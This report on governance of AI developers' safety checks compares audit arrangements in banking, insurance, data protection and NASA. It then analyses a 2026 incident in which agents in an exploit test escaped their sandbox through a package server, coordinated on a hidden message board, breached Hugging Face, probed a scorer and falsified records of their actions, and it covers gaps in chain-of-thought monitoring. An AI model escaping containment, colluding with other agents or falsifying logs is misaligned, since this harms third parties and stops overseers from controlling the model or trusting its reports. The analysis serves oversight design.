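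Such a company could let its three experts monitor the measures and hire an outside auditor who reports to a non-executive director. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Monzo, a British bank that outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. A small developer could do the same as it grows. Until then, it could limit the outside audit to the measures whose failure would be most dangerous. Even a week spent comparing the biological weapons classifier's test set with real requests might be enough to reveal that the test set lacked disguised ones.

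## What happened when other industries combined or separated these roles?

Most of the argument about combined bodies so far rests on reasoning rather than experience, because AI developers have had little time to try the alternatives. Other industries have tried several of them, but their failures usually had more than one cause. If a disaster happened after one body was given both jobs, combining them did not necessarily cause it.

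### Arthur Andersen at Enron

A company whose internal body both monitors and audits can hire an outside auditor to check that body's work. Enron, a Texas energy company, lost much of that protection by using the same firm for internal and outside auditing. Arthur Andersen, its outside auditor, certified its accounts for investors, and in the 1990s Enron also gave the firm much of its internal audit work. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from the outside audit and $27 million from other services.

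Enron's executives used partnerships, some run by its chief financial officer, to keep debts and losses out of the accounts. The company corrected several years of accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December. In February 2002, a committee of directors led by William Powers reported that Andersen, Enron's outside auditor, had charged $5.7 million for advice on some of these partnerships. It also found signs that Andersen had failed to tell the board about weak controls over them. Later that year, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, criticised the directors for letting Andersen do internal audit and consulting work as well.

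Andersen's double role was probably not the main cause of Enron's collapse. Executives set out to mislead investors, and the board had waived the company's code of conduct so that the chief financial officer could run the partnerships. Andersen also advised on the deals and later had to judge how Enron accounted for them, which was a more direct conflict than its internal audit work. Even a fully separate internal audit department might have missed the fraud, or found it and been overruled.

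WorldCom, a telecommunications company, also used Andersen as its outside auditor but kept its own internal auditors. In 2002 a team under Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, discovered that executives had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments, which inflated profits. The chief financial officer asked her to postpone the audit, but she went to the chair of the audit committee instead. A comparison of two companies can't prove much, but WorldCom's internal auditors did find a problem that Andersen had missed.

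Section 201 of the U.S. *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* stops a firm that audits a public company's accounts from selling it certain other services at the same time. Journal of Accountancy lists bookkeeping, legal services and internal audit outsourcing among them. Banham, a journalist, reported one accountant's view that when his firm had to give up internal audit work, it gained when a major competitor took over that work, because the competitor then couldn't bid for the outside audit.

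The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, wrote the detailed rules. They took effect on 6 May 2003, according to FindLaw. Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi found them less definitive than the Act on what counts as a non-audit service. The SEC bans an audit firm from doing internal audit work on a client's accounting controls, financial systems or financial statements, unless the firm can reasonably conclude that it won't have to examine the results in its own audit. A firm could therefore review how efficiently a client runs its warehouses, but not how the client counts the stock in them.

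Section 201 applies to outside firms that audit accounts, so it would not stop an AI developer from creating a combined internal body. But its reasoning also applies to outside assessors, and the SEC's exception offers a practical rule for them, which is that an assessor may do other work for a developer as long as it will never have to assess the results.

### Banks with separate lines that failed

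Banks had separate risk and audit functions well before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still failed. In June 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of banking supervisors from around the world, issued new guidance that drew on the crisis. The guidance, *The internal audit function in banks*, sets out 20 principles for what supervisors should expect of a bank's auditors and how to assess them.

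The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) bars auditors from designing, selecting, implementing or operating particular controls, though they may give advice when managers ask for it. It also says banks should set auditors' pay independently of the business lines and second-line functions the auditors review. Internal audit covers the risk and compliance functions, so if a bank merged them with internal audit, the auditors would be reviewing their own department.

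The Committee also says that the head of internal audit should tell the board when senior management and the risk function disagree significantly about how much risk the bank faces and the risk function has not reported this itself. The same duty would be valuable at an AI developer. Suppose a developer's monitors believe that the classifier misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests, while the chief executive prefers an estimate of 3 per cent. The monitors might accept the lower figure to avoid conflict, and the directors would never learn of the dispute. A separate auditor could tell them, but in a combined body the head of audit might be the person who accepted the lower figure.

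The main evidence that separation can fail comes from Britain, where the cash cost of rescuing banks peaked at £133 billion. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after a scandal over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that the three lines of defence had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. They often followed procedures without using judgement, and nobody was clearly responsible for the result. Some banks got into serious trouble even though their boards came close to best practice on paper.

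At HBOS, one of the banks that needed rescuing, the group risk function had low status relative to the operating divisions. Bright Law's *Case study* calls it a "cardinal area of weakness". In an earlier report on the bank, the parliamentary commission said that successive heads of risk lacked experience in risk management and expected their next promotion to be to another part of HBOS. A head of risk who hopes to run a lending division has a strong reason not to upset the people in charge of it.

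But structure was only part of the problem at HBOS. *The failure of HBOS plc*, a report by Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors. The board knew too little about banking and failed to create a culture that balanced risk and return, which led to a flawed strategy. Better auditors might have warned the directors sooner, but the directors may not have understood the warning.

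The parliamentary commission still wanted the lines kept separate. It recommended that nobody be able to dismiss or discipline the heads of risk, compliance or internal audit without the non-executive directors' agreement, and that a named director be responsible for protecting the independence of each. It also warned that compliance staff who help to develop a product may find it harder to check it later. However, it thought organisational change alone was very unlikely to succeed. In 2016, Britain introduced a regime that makes named senior managers at banks accountable for particular responsibilities, broadly as the commission proposed.

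Industry opinion of the three lines model is more favorable. *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), published by FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, calls the model "a force for good" but also includes a register of things that can and do go wrong.

More recent British cases suggest that many warnings never lead to action. The Chartered IIA, the British professional body for internal auditors, counted 97 fines by the Financial Conduct Authority between 2021 and 2025 and linked 54 per cent of them to failures of internal control. In several cases, internal audit and compliance teams had raised the problem years earlier, but managers had not dealt with it. At least 13 of the fined firms had no internal audit function. The institute has an interest in promoting internal audit, and we can't tell whether internal audit reduces the chance of a fine without knowing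 how many unfined firms also lack it.

The experience of banks applies well to AI developers in one respect. The researchers who train a new model may have much the same standing as traders once had at banks, since the company's revenue and reputation depend on them. If monitors earn less and their careers depend on those researchers' approval, formally separating them from the researchers won't help them much. AI developers are worse placed than banks in two other respects. The Basel Committee expects supervisors to meet a bank's auditors regularly and to challenge their work, and most AI developers have no supervisor that does this. Banks also learn from bad loans because borrowers eventually stop paying, whereas a developer may never find out about a dangerous request that its classifier let through.

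### The exception for small insurers

EU insurance law contains a detailed rule on whether auditors can hold a second job. Under the EU's Solvency II regime, an insurer must have four "key functions": risk management, compliance, internal audit and an actuarial function, which checks the estimates of future claims. EIOPA's *Internal audit function*, a page in the European insurance regulator's online rulebook, reproduces Article 271 of the delegated regulation. The article begins by forbidding internal auditors to take responsibility for any other function. It then allows them to carry out other key functions if the insurer meets three conditions:

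- The arrangement is appropriate to the nature, scale and complexity of the insurer's risks.
- It creates no conflict of interest for the auditors.
- Keeping auditors who do nothing else would cost a disproportionate amount relative to the insurer's total administrative expenses.

All three conditions must hold at once, so being small is not enough. The article sets no percentage for the cost condition. For example, an insurer that spends €2 million a year on administration might need a full-time auditor at €150,000, or 7.5 per cent of the total, and could make a reasonable case for the exception. An AI developer with administrative expenses of $1 billion might need ten auditors at $500,000 each, or 0.5 per cent, and would find the same case very hard to make.

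The conflict of interest condition is stricter than it first appears. Article 271 requires the audit plan to cover the insurer's whole system of governance, including risk management, so an auditor who also runs risk management would eventually have to audit it. The insurer could have somebody else do that part, as the Institute of Internal Auditors requires when a head of audit takes on other duties, but it would then have to pay for the extra auditor it had hoped to avoid. Regulators also tell insurers to keep internal audit out of operational work and free from undue influence by other key functions, in guidelines reproduced in Better Regulation's *Section 8* (2015).

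EU law is stricter about pension funds. Better Regulation also reproduces a rule that lets one person or "organisational unit" carry out several of a fund's key functions, except internal audit, which must be independent of the others. A small fund may therefore combine risk management with actuarial work, but not with internal audit. Of these laws, this one perhaps comes closest to directly addressing whether one body can both monitor and audit an AI developer's safety measures, and it implies that one body cannot.

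According to the law firm Ashurst, an amendment to the insurance rules should also apply from 30 January 2027, and insurers that rely on the Article 271 exception will need to check their position against the new text. Captive International, a trade publication, explains that smaller insurers will find it easier to combine the risk, actuarial and compliance functions with other key functions "besides internal audit". Lawmakers wanted to reduce costs for small firms but still treated audit as a special case.

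Nobody seems to have measured how well the exception works by comparing insurers that use it with similar ones that do not, so it is evidence only of what regulators will tolerate. It is still a reasonable template for an exception for AI developers. A small insurer usually has small liabilities, but a small developer can have a dangerous model, so for AI the first condition would have to depend on the model's capabilities rather than the company's size.

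### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. Article 39 includes "the related audits" in the monitoring task, so EU law already has one person both monitor and audit, at least in the loose sense of audit. Under Article 38, the organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, which is not necessarily the board, and may have other duties if these don't create a conflict of interest.

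The EU's Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict of interest in *X-FAB Dresden* (case C-453/21), decided on 9 February 2023. The data protection officer at X-FAB, a chipmaker, also chaired its works council, the elected body that represents employees. The company removed him from the data protection post in 2017 after the regional data protection authority objected to him holding both roles. He sued to keep the post, and Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU court how to interpret the GDPR.

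The judges ruled that a conflict may exist if the officer's other duties include deciding why and how personal data are processed. National courts must decide this case by case, considering the organisation's structure and internal policies. The German court then ruled against the officer in June 2023. A works council decides which employee data to request from the company and how to use them, so the officer, who chaired the council, would have had to check decisions he helped to make. The company did not have to show that he had favoured the council.

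This test is easy to apply to the biological weapons classifier. Someone who decides what the classifier should block, or where to set the threshold, determines its objectives and methods, so they shouldn't also monitor it. An engineer who only maintains the servers might pass the test. Like the EU's Code of Practice for AI, the test separates designing an activity from checking it. The court did not have to decide whether the officer could audit his own monitoring.

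In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer was also head of compliance, risk management and audit. The company argued that these were advisory roles. The authority replied, in effect, that the head of a department is responsible for how it uses personal data, and that nobody can independently check a department they run. An AI developer could create the same conflict of interest if the head of its monitoring team also ran the team that investigates suspicious users. The monitoring might look purely advisory on paper, but its head would also have major operational decisions to defend.

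The GDPR only partly supports having a combined body at an AI developer. If a data protection officer's audits are too gentle, the problem is less serious because regulators can also investigate and fine the organisation. An AI developer's internal team, by contrast, would often be the only body with regular access to the relevant logs.

### NASA's technical authority after Columbia

After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on 1 February 2003, killing its seven crew, NASA's advisers recommended that a single body write technical standards, decide when projects could depart from them and verify that a spacecraft was ready to fly. Internal auditors would find this combination of roles rather odd. During *Columbia*'s launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged a wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not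 obtain them.

In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The shuttle programme was responsible for meeting the launch schedule, could waive its own technical requirements, and paid for much of the safety work meant to keep it in check. The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority. The table matches the authority's main duties with the roles they resemble at an AI developer.

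| Duty of the proposed authority | Closest role at an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Set technical standards | Writing the safety framework |
| Grant all waivers of those standards | Approving exceptions to a release rule |
| Analyse trends and risks | Monitoring |
| Run the hazard reporting systems | Monitoring |
| Decide which events count as anomalies | Setting the rules for grading test results |
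| Independently verify that the shuttle is ready to launch | Assurance before a release |

By the standards of internal audit, this authority would constantly have reviewed its own work. For example, if it granted a waiver in March and verified launch readiness in April, it would have had to judge the consequences of its own waiver. The investigators were more concerned that NASA's headquarters fund the authority directly and that it have no responsibility for schedule or cost. They also recommended another check, in which the safety office at headquarters would take direct control of the shuttle programme's safety staff.

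NASA first placed the authority under its chief engineer, who gave selected engineers formal warrants to make technical decisions. From about 2006 it moved to separate technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for crew health. These specialists work alongside projects but can take a disagreement up a line of management that does not include the project manager. NASA kept the role separate from schedule and cost, but split up duties that the investigators had wanted in one place.

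The new arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both advised against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam on part of the tank might still come loose. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and the two officials did not pursue their objections further for the same reason. *Discovery* flew in July and returned safely, though that doesn't show that Griffin was right about the risk. Unlike the engineers' worries about *Columbia*, the officials' objections reached the person who made the decision.

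The shuttle flew 22 missions after the accident without losing another crew. Before that, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Even if the risk per flight had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been:

(1 − 2 ÷ 113)²² ≈ 0.68

NASA would therefore have had about a two in three chance of this record even without any improvement. It had also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle's heat shield in orbit, so any improvement may owe more to these engineering changes than to changes in how NASA was organised.

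For AI developers, the most useful part of the proposal is probably the control over waivers. A developer's release rule does little if the executive responsible for the launch date can grant exceptions to it, which is another reason to give such powers to monitors who have no responsibility for that date. The comparison is weaker after release, because engineers could inspect a shuttle on the ground between flights, while a model stays in use and its users keep finding new ways to misuse it. Its monitors therefore have to keep working long after someone has verified that it was ready.

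### Studies of auditors with two roles

Schuett lists several studies of how hard internal auditors find it to stay independent of senior management. A few other studies test more directly what happens when auditors take on a second role.

*Internal audit involvement in enterprise risk management* (de Zwaan, Stewart and Subramaniam, 2011) describes an experiment with 117 certified internal auditors in Australia. The participants read about a company whose risk procedures had broken down, and judged how willing its internal auditor would be to report this to the audit committee. Different versions of the story changed how involved the internal auditor was in managing risk and how strong the auditor's relationship with the committee was. Participants expected an auditor who was more involved in managing risk to be less willing to report the breakdown. The strength of the relationship with the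 committee had no clear effect.

The first result supports the worry that a body that both monitors and audits an AI developer would hold back bad news about its own monitoring. The second casts some doubt on a popular remedy, giving the head of that body regular access to the directors. But the participants were judging a fictional auditor in a short written case, and they may have overestimated or underestimated how reluctant real auditors would be to report bad news. The study also does not estimate how many real failures go unreported.

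In *An Examination of Internal Auditor Objectivity* (2004), Ahlawat and Lowe gave practising internal auditors the same disputed valuation in a company takeover, but told some that they worked for the buyer and others that they worked for the seller. Some participants were in-house auditors, while others came from accounting firms that sold internal audit services. Both groups favoured the side they were told to represent, and the in-house auditors did so more strongly. The task concerned a takeover rather than risk management, so the study is only indirect evidence about combined bodies, but it suggests that professional training is not enough to stop auditors from taking their employer's side.

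Before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, some American companies, including Enron, bought internal audit services from their outside auditor. *Internal Audit Outsourcing and the Risk of Misleading or Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Prawitt, Sharp and Wood, 2012) found that these companies had a lower estimated risk of misleading accounts than companies that kept the work in-house or gave it to a different firm. The outside auditor may have learned more about its client by doing both jobs. Alternatively, companies with careful managers may have been more likely to buy the extra work, in which case the arrangement itself may have had no effect.

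This result counts against treating Enron as proof that combining roles makes checking worse. It is weaker support for a combined body inside an AI developer, because Prawitt and colleagues studied an outside firm that took on inside work. Such a firm could face lawsuits if it approved false accounts, so it had a strong reason to act on what it learned. A developer's own staff would seldom have that reason, and much of what they learned would concern mistakes made by their own department.

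## Can one body cover biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks?

One body can check how a company manages all three kinds of risk, but it needs different specialists to judge whether the safety measures work. A biologist who can see that a test set omits an important kind of request may not know whether a sandbox is secure. The problem arises in both monitoring and internal audit, since a company could give either job to a single team or to a separate team for each risk domain.

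### How the domains differ for a checker

In biology, the main threat is a user who wants help that the model should refuse. Nobody can test a classifier by letting people make a pathogen, so checkers rely on substitutes, such as experts' opinions on how much an answer would help an attacker. Failures are hard to find among millions of ordinary conversations, and any harm may come months later. The biology changes fairly slowly, but users keep finding new ways to disguise a request. A good set of dangerous test requests is itself sensitive, and governments classify some of what they know about biological threats, so an auditor without a security clearance may be unable to read part of the evidence.

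Cyber risk comes from users who want the model's help to break into other people's systems, and from thieves who want the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safety measures. The evidence is more direct than in biology, since testers can let a model attack a practice system and see whether it gets in. Real failures are also more visible, because victims often notice a break-in and intruders tend to leave traces. But the threat changes quickly. Gomez and colleagues point out that in August 2025 Anthropic described attackers who still directed its model closely, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

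With loss of control, the threat is the model itself. Assessors study how it behaves in tests and what it writes in its reasoning, but a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and an agent with enough access may alter the records of what it did. Neither problem has a close equivalent in biology. The field is also young. Established qualifications exist for security auditors, but a company would struggle to find any for judging whether a model hides its goals.

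The domains overlap as well. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's classifiers, so a security failure can also create a biological risk. A model that escapes from a sandbox has to exploit weaknesses in computer systems, which makes the escape a cyberattack too.

### The same questions for a classifier and a sandbox

Many audit questions apply in every domain, even if judging the answers takes different skills. The table compares the biological weapons classifier with a sandbox for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running programs and using other tools.

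| Question | Classifier | Sandbox | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in place everywhere it should be? | Does every public version of the model run behind it? | Does every test that needs isolation run inside it? | Any competent auditor |
| Who can make exceptions? | Who exempted a vaccine laboratory, and did anyone record why? | Who opened an internet connection for one experiment, and did anyone close it? | Any competent auditor |
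| Has anyone tested it since it last changed? | Since engineers last retrained it? | Since engineers last connected a new service to it? | Any competent auditor |
| What happens after an alarm? | Who reads the flagged conversations, and how soon? | Who receives the alert, and can that person stop the test? | Any competent auditor |
| Do the tests resemble real attacks? | Do they include the disguises a knowledgeable attacker would use? | Do they cover the services around the sandbox as well as the sandbox itself? | A biologist; a security engineer |
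| What counts as a failure? | Does an answer help an attacker if it leaves out one step? | Are agents that leave each other notes a curiosity or a danger? | A biologist; an alignment researcher |
| How much harm could still get through? | How many dangerous requests succeed, and how useful are the answers? | Could the next, more capable model escape? | Specialists, who may disagree |

An auditor with no scientific training could answer the first four questions by reading records, checking samples and interviewing staff. These questions matter as much as the specialist ones, because even an excellent classifier gives no protection on a version of the model that runs without it.

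A generalist might accept an answer that is true but misleading. For example, staff might honestly report that agents in a sandbox have no direct internet access, even though the agents can reach a server that does. A generalist might record this as "no internet access", whereas a security engineer would immediately ask whether the agents can reach such a server.

### Three levels of audit

Gomez and colleagues divide audits of AI safety into three levels. A model-level audit examines what the model can do and whether measures such as classifiers and refusals work under attack. A system-level audit examines what surrounds the model, including access controls, logs, monitoring, security of the model weights and incident response. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions, what information they have and whether warnings reach them. The table gives the ratings for each level and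 for an audit that combines them.

| Level | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | Low | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on judgement, not measurements. They rate model-level audits as expensive because they require scarce AI safety specialists and repeated tests, and they expect the findings to become outdated quickly as users discover new ways around the safety measures. System-level audits can use methods from ordinary IT and security auditing, while governance-level audits consist mainly of interviews, document reviews and walkthroughs.

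For the same reasons, governance and system-level work is much easier to share across domains than model-level work. A governance auditor can ask who approved a release and what that person knew, whether the risk was a pathogen or a cyberattack. At the system level, one set of logs and one on-call team may serve several domains. But an auditor who tests a biological weapons classifier learns little about whether a model would sabotage its developer, although skills such as designing a fair sample carry over.

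Suppose that, for each domain, a model-level audit takes 30 working days, a system-level audit 20 and a governance-level audit 10. Three separate bodies that each did everything would need 180 days. A single body could do the governance audit once for all three domains. If it could also share half of the system-level work, it would need:

(3 × 30) + (10 + 3 × 10) + 10 = 140 days

That saves more than a fifth, but specialist work on the models still takes up most of the time.

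Some of the ratings look optimistic. Governance findings go stale slowly only if the organisation is stable, and AI developers often aren't. OpenAI reorganised its safety staff in 2026, and Anthropic has revised its safety policy several times since February. Gomez and colleagues warn that Anthropic's growth to 1,300 employees in 2025 could change its risks between yearly audits. The "low" rating for how fast the combined audit goes stale is also debatable. Gomez and colleagues argue that controls at one level can compensate for weaknesses at another, but including an out-of-date classifier test in a combined audit doesn't make the test current.

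The levels also depend on one another. A system-level audit can establish whether the company would notice a user getting around the classifier, but not how often users succeed. A body that covered only the work that is easy to share could therefore reassure the board about alarms and approvals without knowing how much danger those safeguards had to contain.

A single body would also need more than one audit schedule. Gomez and colleagues suggest yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and audits every three or six months for fast-changing, high-risk areas. They also suggest auditing more often after a safety incident or an unexpected gain in a model's capabilities.

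### The Hugging Face incident

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 combined a cyber test, a failure of containment and unauthorised cooperation between agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software, with some safeguards switched off to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in a sandbox that was supposed to cut them off from the internet and, in these tests, from one another. But they could reach Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages, and found ways to use it to get onto the internet and to leave each other messages.

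Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

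OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. The table follows the account in the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What they found | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team, not named | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Not stated |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an alert from a cybersecurity tool | Suspicious network traffic, which they traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
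| 5 July | Incident responders, after the server failed | Somebody had gained administrator-level control of the package server | They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Responders, after another alert from a cybersecurity tool | Unusual use of internal credentials, then credentials from Hugging Face | They stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

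OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, might also have caught the agents sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors already covered many important training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on the tests in this incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the point where the agents escaped the sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

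The replay gives a somewhat favourable picture of the monitors, because OpenAI had by then improved their ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. Still, an auditor without specialist knowledge could have found the original gap by comparing a list of every activity in which agents used tools with a list of the activities that the monitors covered.

Other faults would have taken more expertise to find. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses in the package server, which a security engineer might have looked for. The test itself was also a problem, as it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 per cent came from that group. During earlier training, agents had sometimes received rewards for getting answers by methods the company did not intend,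 which can teach a model to use such methods again. An alignment researcher would be more likely than a security engineer to check for such rewards.

OpenAI describes the agents' attempts to find solutions online as a main driver of the incident, but METR found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly about learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have an answer and are checking whether the scorer will accept it.

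Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These findings may be about different records, but an auditor would have to find out which records agents can alter before sampling them. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis of more than a thousand long transcripts to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable.

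### Did divided coverage play a part?

Divided coverage probably contributed to the slow response, but the published reports don't prove it. One team knew about the message board in late May. On 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know of it or did not see why it mattered. If that team worked on training and the leaders worked on security, which seems plausible, an observation about the models' behaviour did not reach the people repairing the server.

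The repair also fits this explanation. Responders treated the July problem as a compromised server, so they blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt it. Agents found another way to the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server went online. Someone who asked why the agents kept looking for a way out might have kept the tests closed for longer. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as models turning to misaligned strategies for hard tasks. Its first public statement, on 21 July, appeared under the heading "Security" (OpenAI, 2026).

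Outside commentators have disagreed along similar lines. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* mentions experts who suspect the test environment was badly built, but argues that they miss the point if they treat the incident as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue. Both groups could be right about the part they describe, since these agents tested the sandbox harder than better-behaved agents would have, and a better sandbox would still have stopped them.

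Divided coverage does less to explain the events of 27 June. The same responders knew about the network traffic, the test and the message board, and on-call staff still advised against stopping, which looks more like poor judgement about what was serious. The leaders on 5 July were unaware of the message board even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. This might have been an ordinary failure to pass information on, which can happen within a single team.

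OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the agents in May, say whether that team told anyone, or give the reasons for the decision on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no reasoning from employees. METR can't fill these gaps because its work did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, OpenAI's planned remedies or the earlier incidents in training. In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the practices that shaped its response. It had already acknowledged that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. This confirms that warnings were mishandled, but not that the boundaries between domains were the reason.

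OpenAI's planned changes suggest it sees those boundaries as part of the problem. It intends to specify which security, safety and other teams must join the response to a misalignment incident, and who can stop a test or approve its restart. In the technical report, OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A later example is "agent spam", the company's term for agents posting on other organisations' websites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) quotes the company's view that such behaviour can fall outside security categories altogether.

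### One generalist body

The simplest arrangement is a single team of generalists that checks every domain. It would apply one standard throughout and could see connections that separate teams would miss. At OpenAI, such a team might have noticed that the monitors did not cover ExploitGym, and it would have been an obvious place to report the message board.

A generalist body's weakness is that it would have to take the designers' word on technical matters. If they had told it that the sandbox had passed its tests, it might not have asked whether those tests included new attacks on the package server. It would also tend to check what it understood. IT and security auditing are established professions, so it would probably be strongest on cyber risk and weakest on biology and loss of control. Its yearly plan might look balanced, with the same number of audits in each domain, even if the biological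 audits mostly checked signatures.

A generalist monitoring team can compensate for some of this with rules that do not depend on understanding an alert. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A responder who doesn't know why agents are leaving each other notes can still follow that rule. On 27 June, by contrast, the test seems to have been allowed to continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Some pauses will interrupt harmless work, and a company must be willing to accept that.

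### One body per domain

Separate bodies for biology, cyber and loss of control would each have the expertise to challenge the designers. The biological body could hold the necessary clearances and share its test requests with only a small group. The cyber body could test every month, while the biological body could spend longer on each study.

It is hard to decide which team should handle an event like the Hugging Face incident. The cyber team might regard the message board as odd behaviour by a model, and the loss-of-control team might regard it as a flaw in a server, so each could reasonably leave it to the other. A fourth team for containment would handle this problem, but the next unexpected behaviour might still be outside all four teams' responsibilities.

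Separate bodies also tend to develop separate standards. A finding that the biological team calls "serious" might be "moderate" to the cyber team, which sees successful attacks every week. Directors who compare the two reports could then spend money on the wrong problem. In a small field, specialists may share the designers' blind spots because they have probably worked with them for years.

### A common core with specialists

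In a third arrangement, a permanent core team would do the work common to all domains and bring in specialists for each one. The core team would check approvals, alarms and coverage, and maintain one scale for rating how serious findings are. Biologists, security engineers and alignment researchers would judge the test sets, sandboxes and models. These specialists could be employees from parts of the company that did not design the measure, or outsiders, as in the mixed arrangement that Gomez and colleagues favour.

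Secrecy is a smaller obstacle in this arrangement than it may seem. A biologist with the right clearance could tell the core that the test set omits two important classes of request without describing either. That would be enough for the core to demand a repair and check that someone made it. The core would have to trust the biologist, though it could sometimes ask a second specialist to judge the same sample without seeing the first verdict. If the two disagreed often, the directors should hear about that too.

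The main risk is that nobody calls the right specialist. Gomez and colleagues warn that when internal and external auditors work together, people can be unsure who is responsible for a finding or for fixing the problem. The core also has to recognise when it needs help, which is hardest with a new kind of problem. A company could reduce this risk by sending every report that fits no category to the core, and by requiring the core to consult specialists from at least two domains before closing the report.

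Such a rule would have given the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May a place to report it, and the responders who investigated the network traffic in June could have found that report. A security engineer and an alignment researcher would then have discussed it before the tests resumed in July. They might still have let the tests resume, since nobody had seen agents carry out an attack like this before, but they would have had much more of the relevant information.

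For monitoring, the core also has to respond quickly. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet through a configuration error. Business Today reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Few companies could keep a specialist from every domain on duty around the clock, but they could have a small team that stops the activity and calls in the right specialist. Internal audit can schedule its specialists weeks ahead.

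The common core is the best choice for a large developer because it gives generalists the work they can do well and makes someone responsible for unusual events. But it also gives the head of the core a lot of influence over what the company looks for. If that person thinks loss of control is far-fetched, specialists in that domain may go a long time without being called in. The board could prevent this by setting a minimum amount of specialist work in each domain.

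### Who adds up the total risk

Even if every domain's risk is acceptable, the total may not be. Suppose a board will accept a 2 per cent chance of a severe incident each year. The biological, cyber and loss-of-control teams each estimate a 1 per cent chance in their own domain, and each assures the board that it is within the limit. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe incident is:

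1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

The company is over its limit even though no team has made a mistake. Real estimates are far less precise than this, particularly for loss of control, so their sum may deserve little confidence. Somebody should still compare the estimates and check whether the teams mean the same thing by "severe".

That person also has to look for measures that several domains depend on. A biological team that reports a 3 per cent miss rate for its classifier is assuming that users reach the model through the classifier. A thief could run a stolen copy without it, so the estimate depends partly on how well another team protects the weights. Monitoring tools can be a shared weakness too. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems in July could read credentials belonging to its cybersecurity monitoring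 tool. If an intruder disabled such a tool, every domain that relied on it would lose that protection.

OpenAI now does some of this combined assessment for each model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews as a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public, with an evaluation at each stage of whether the combined protections are sufficient. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these judgements, so it is unclear how often it does. Assessing the combined protections around one model is also easier than assessing the combined risk from different kinds of harm across all of a company's models.

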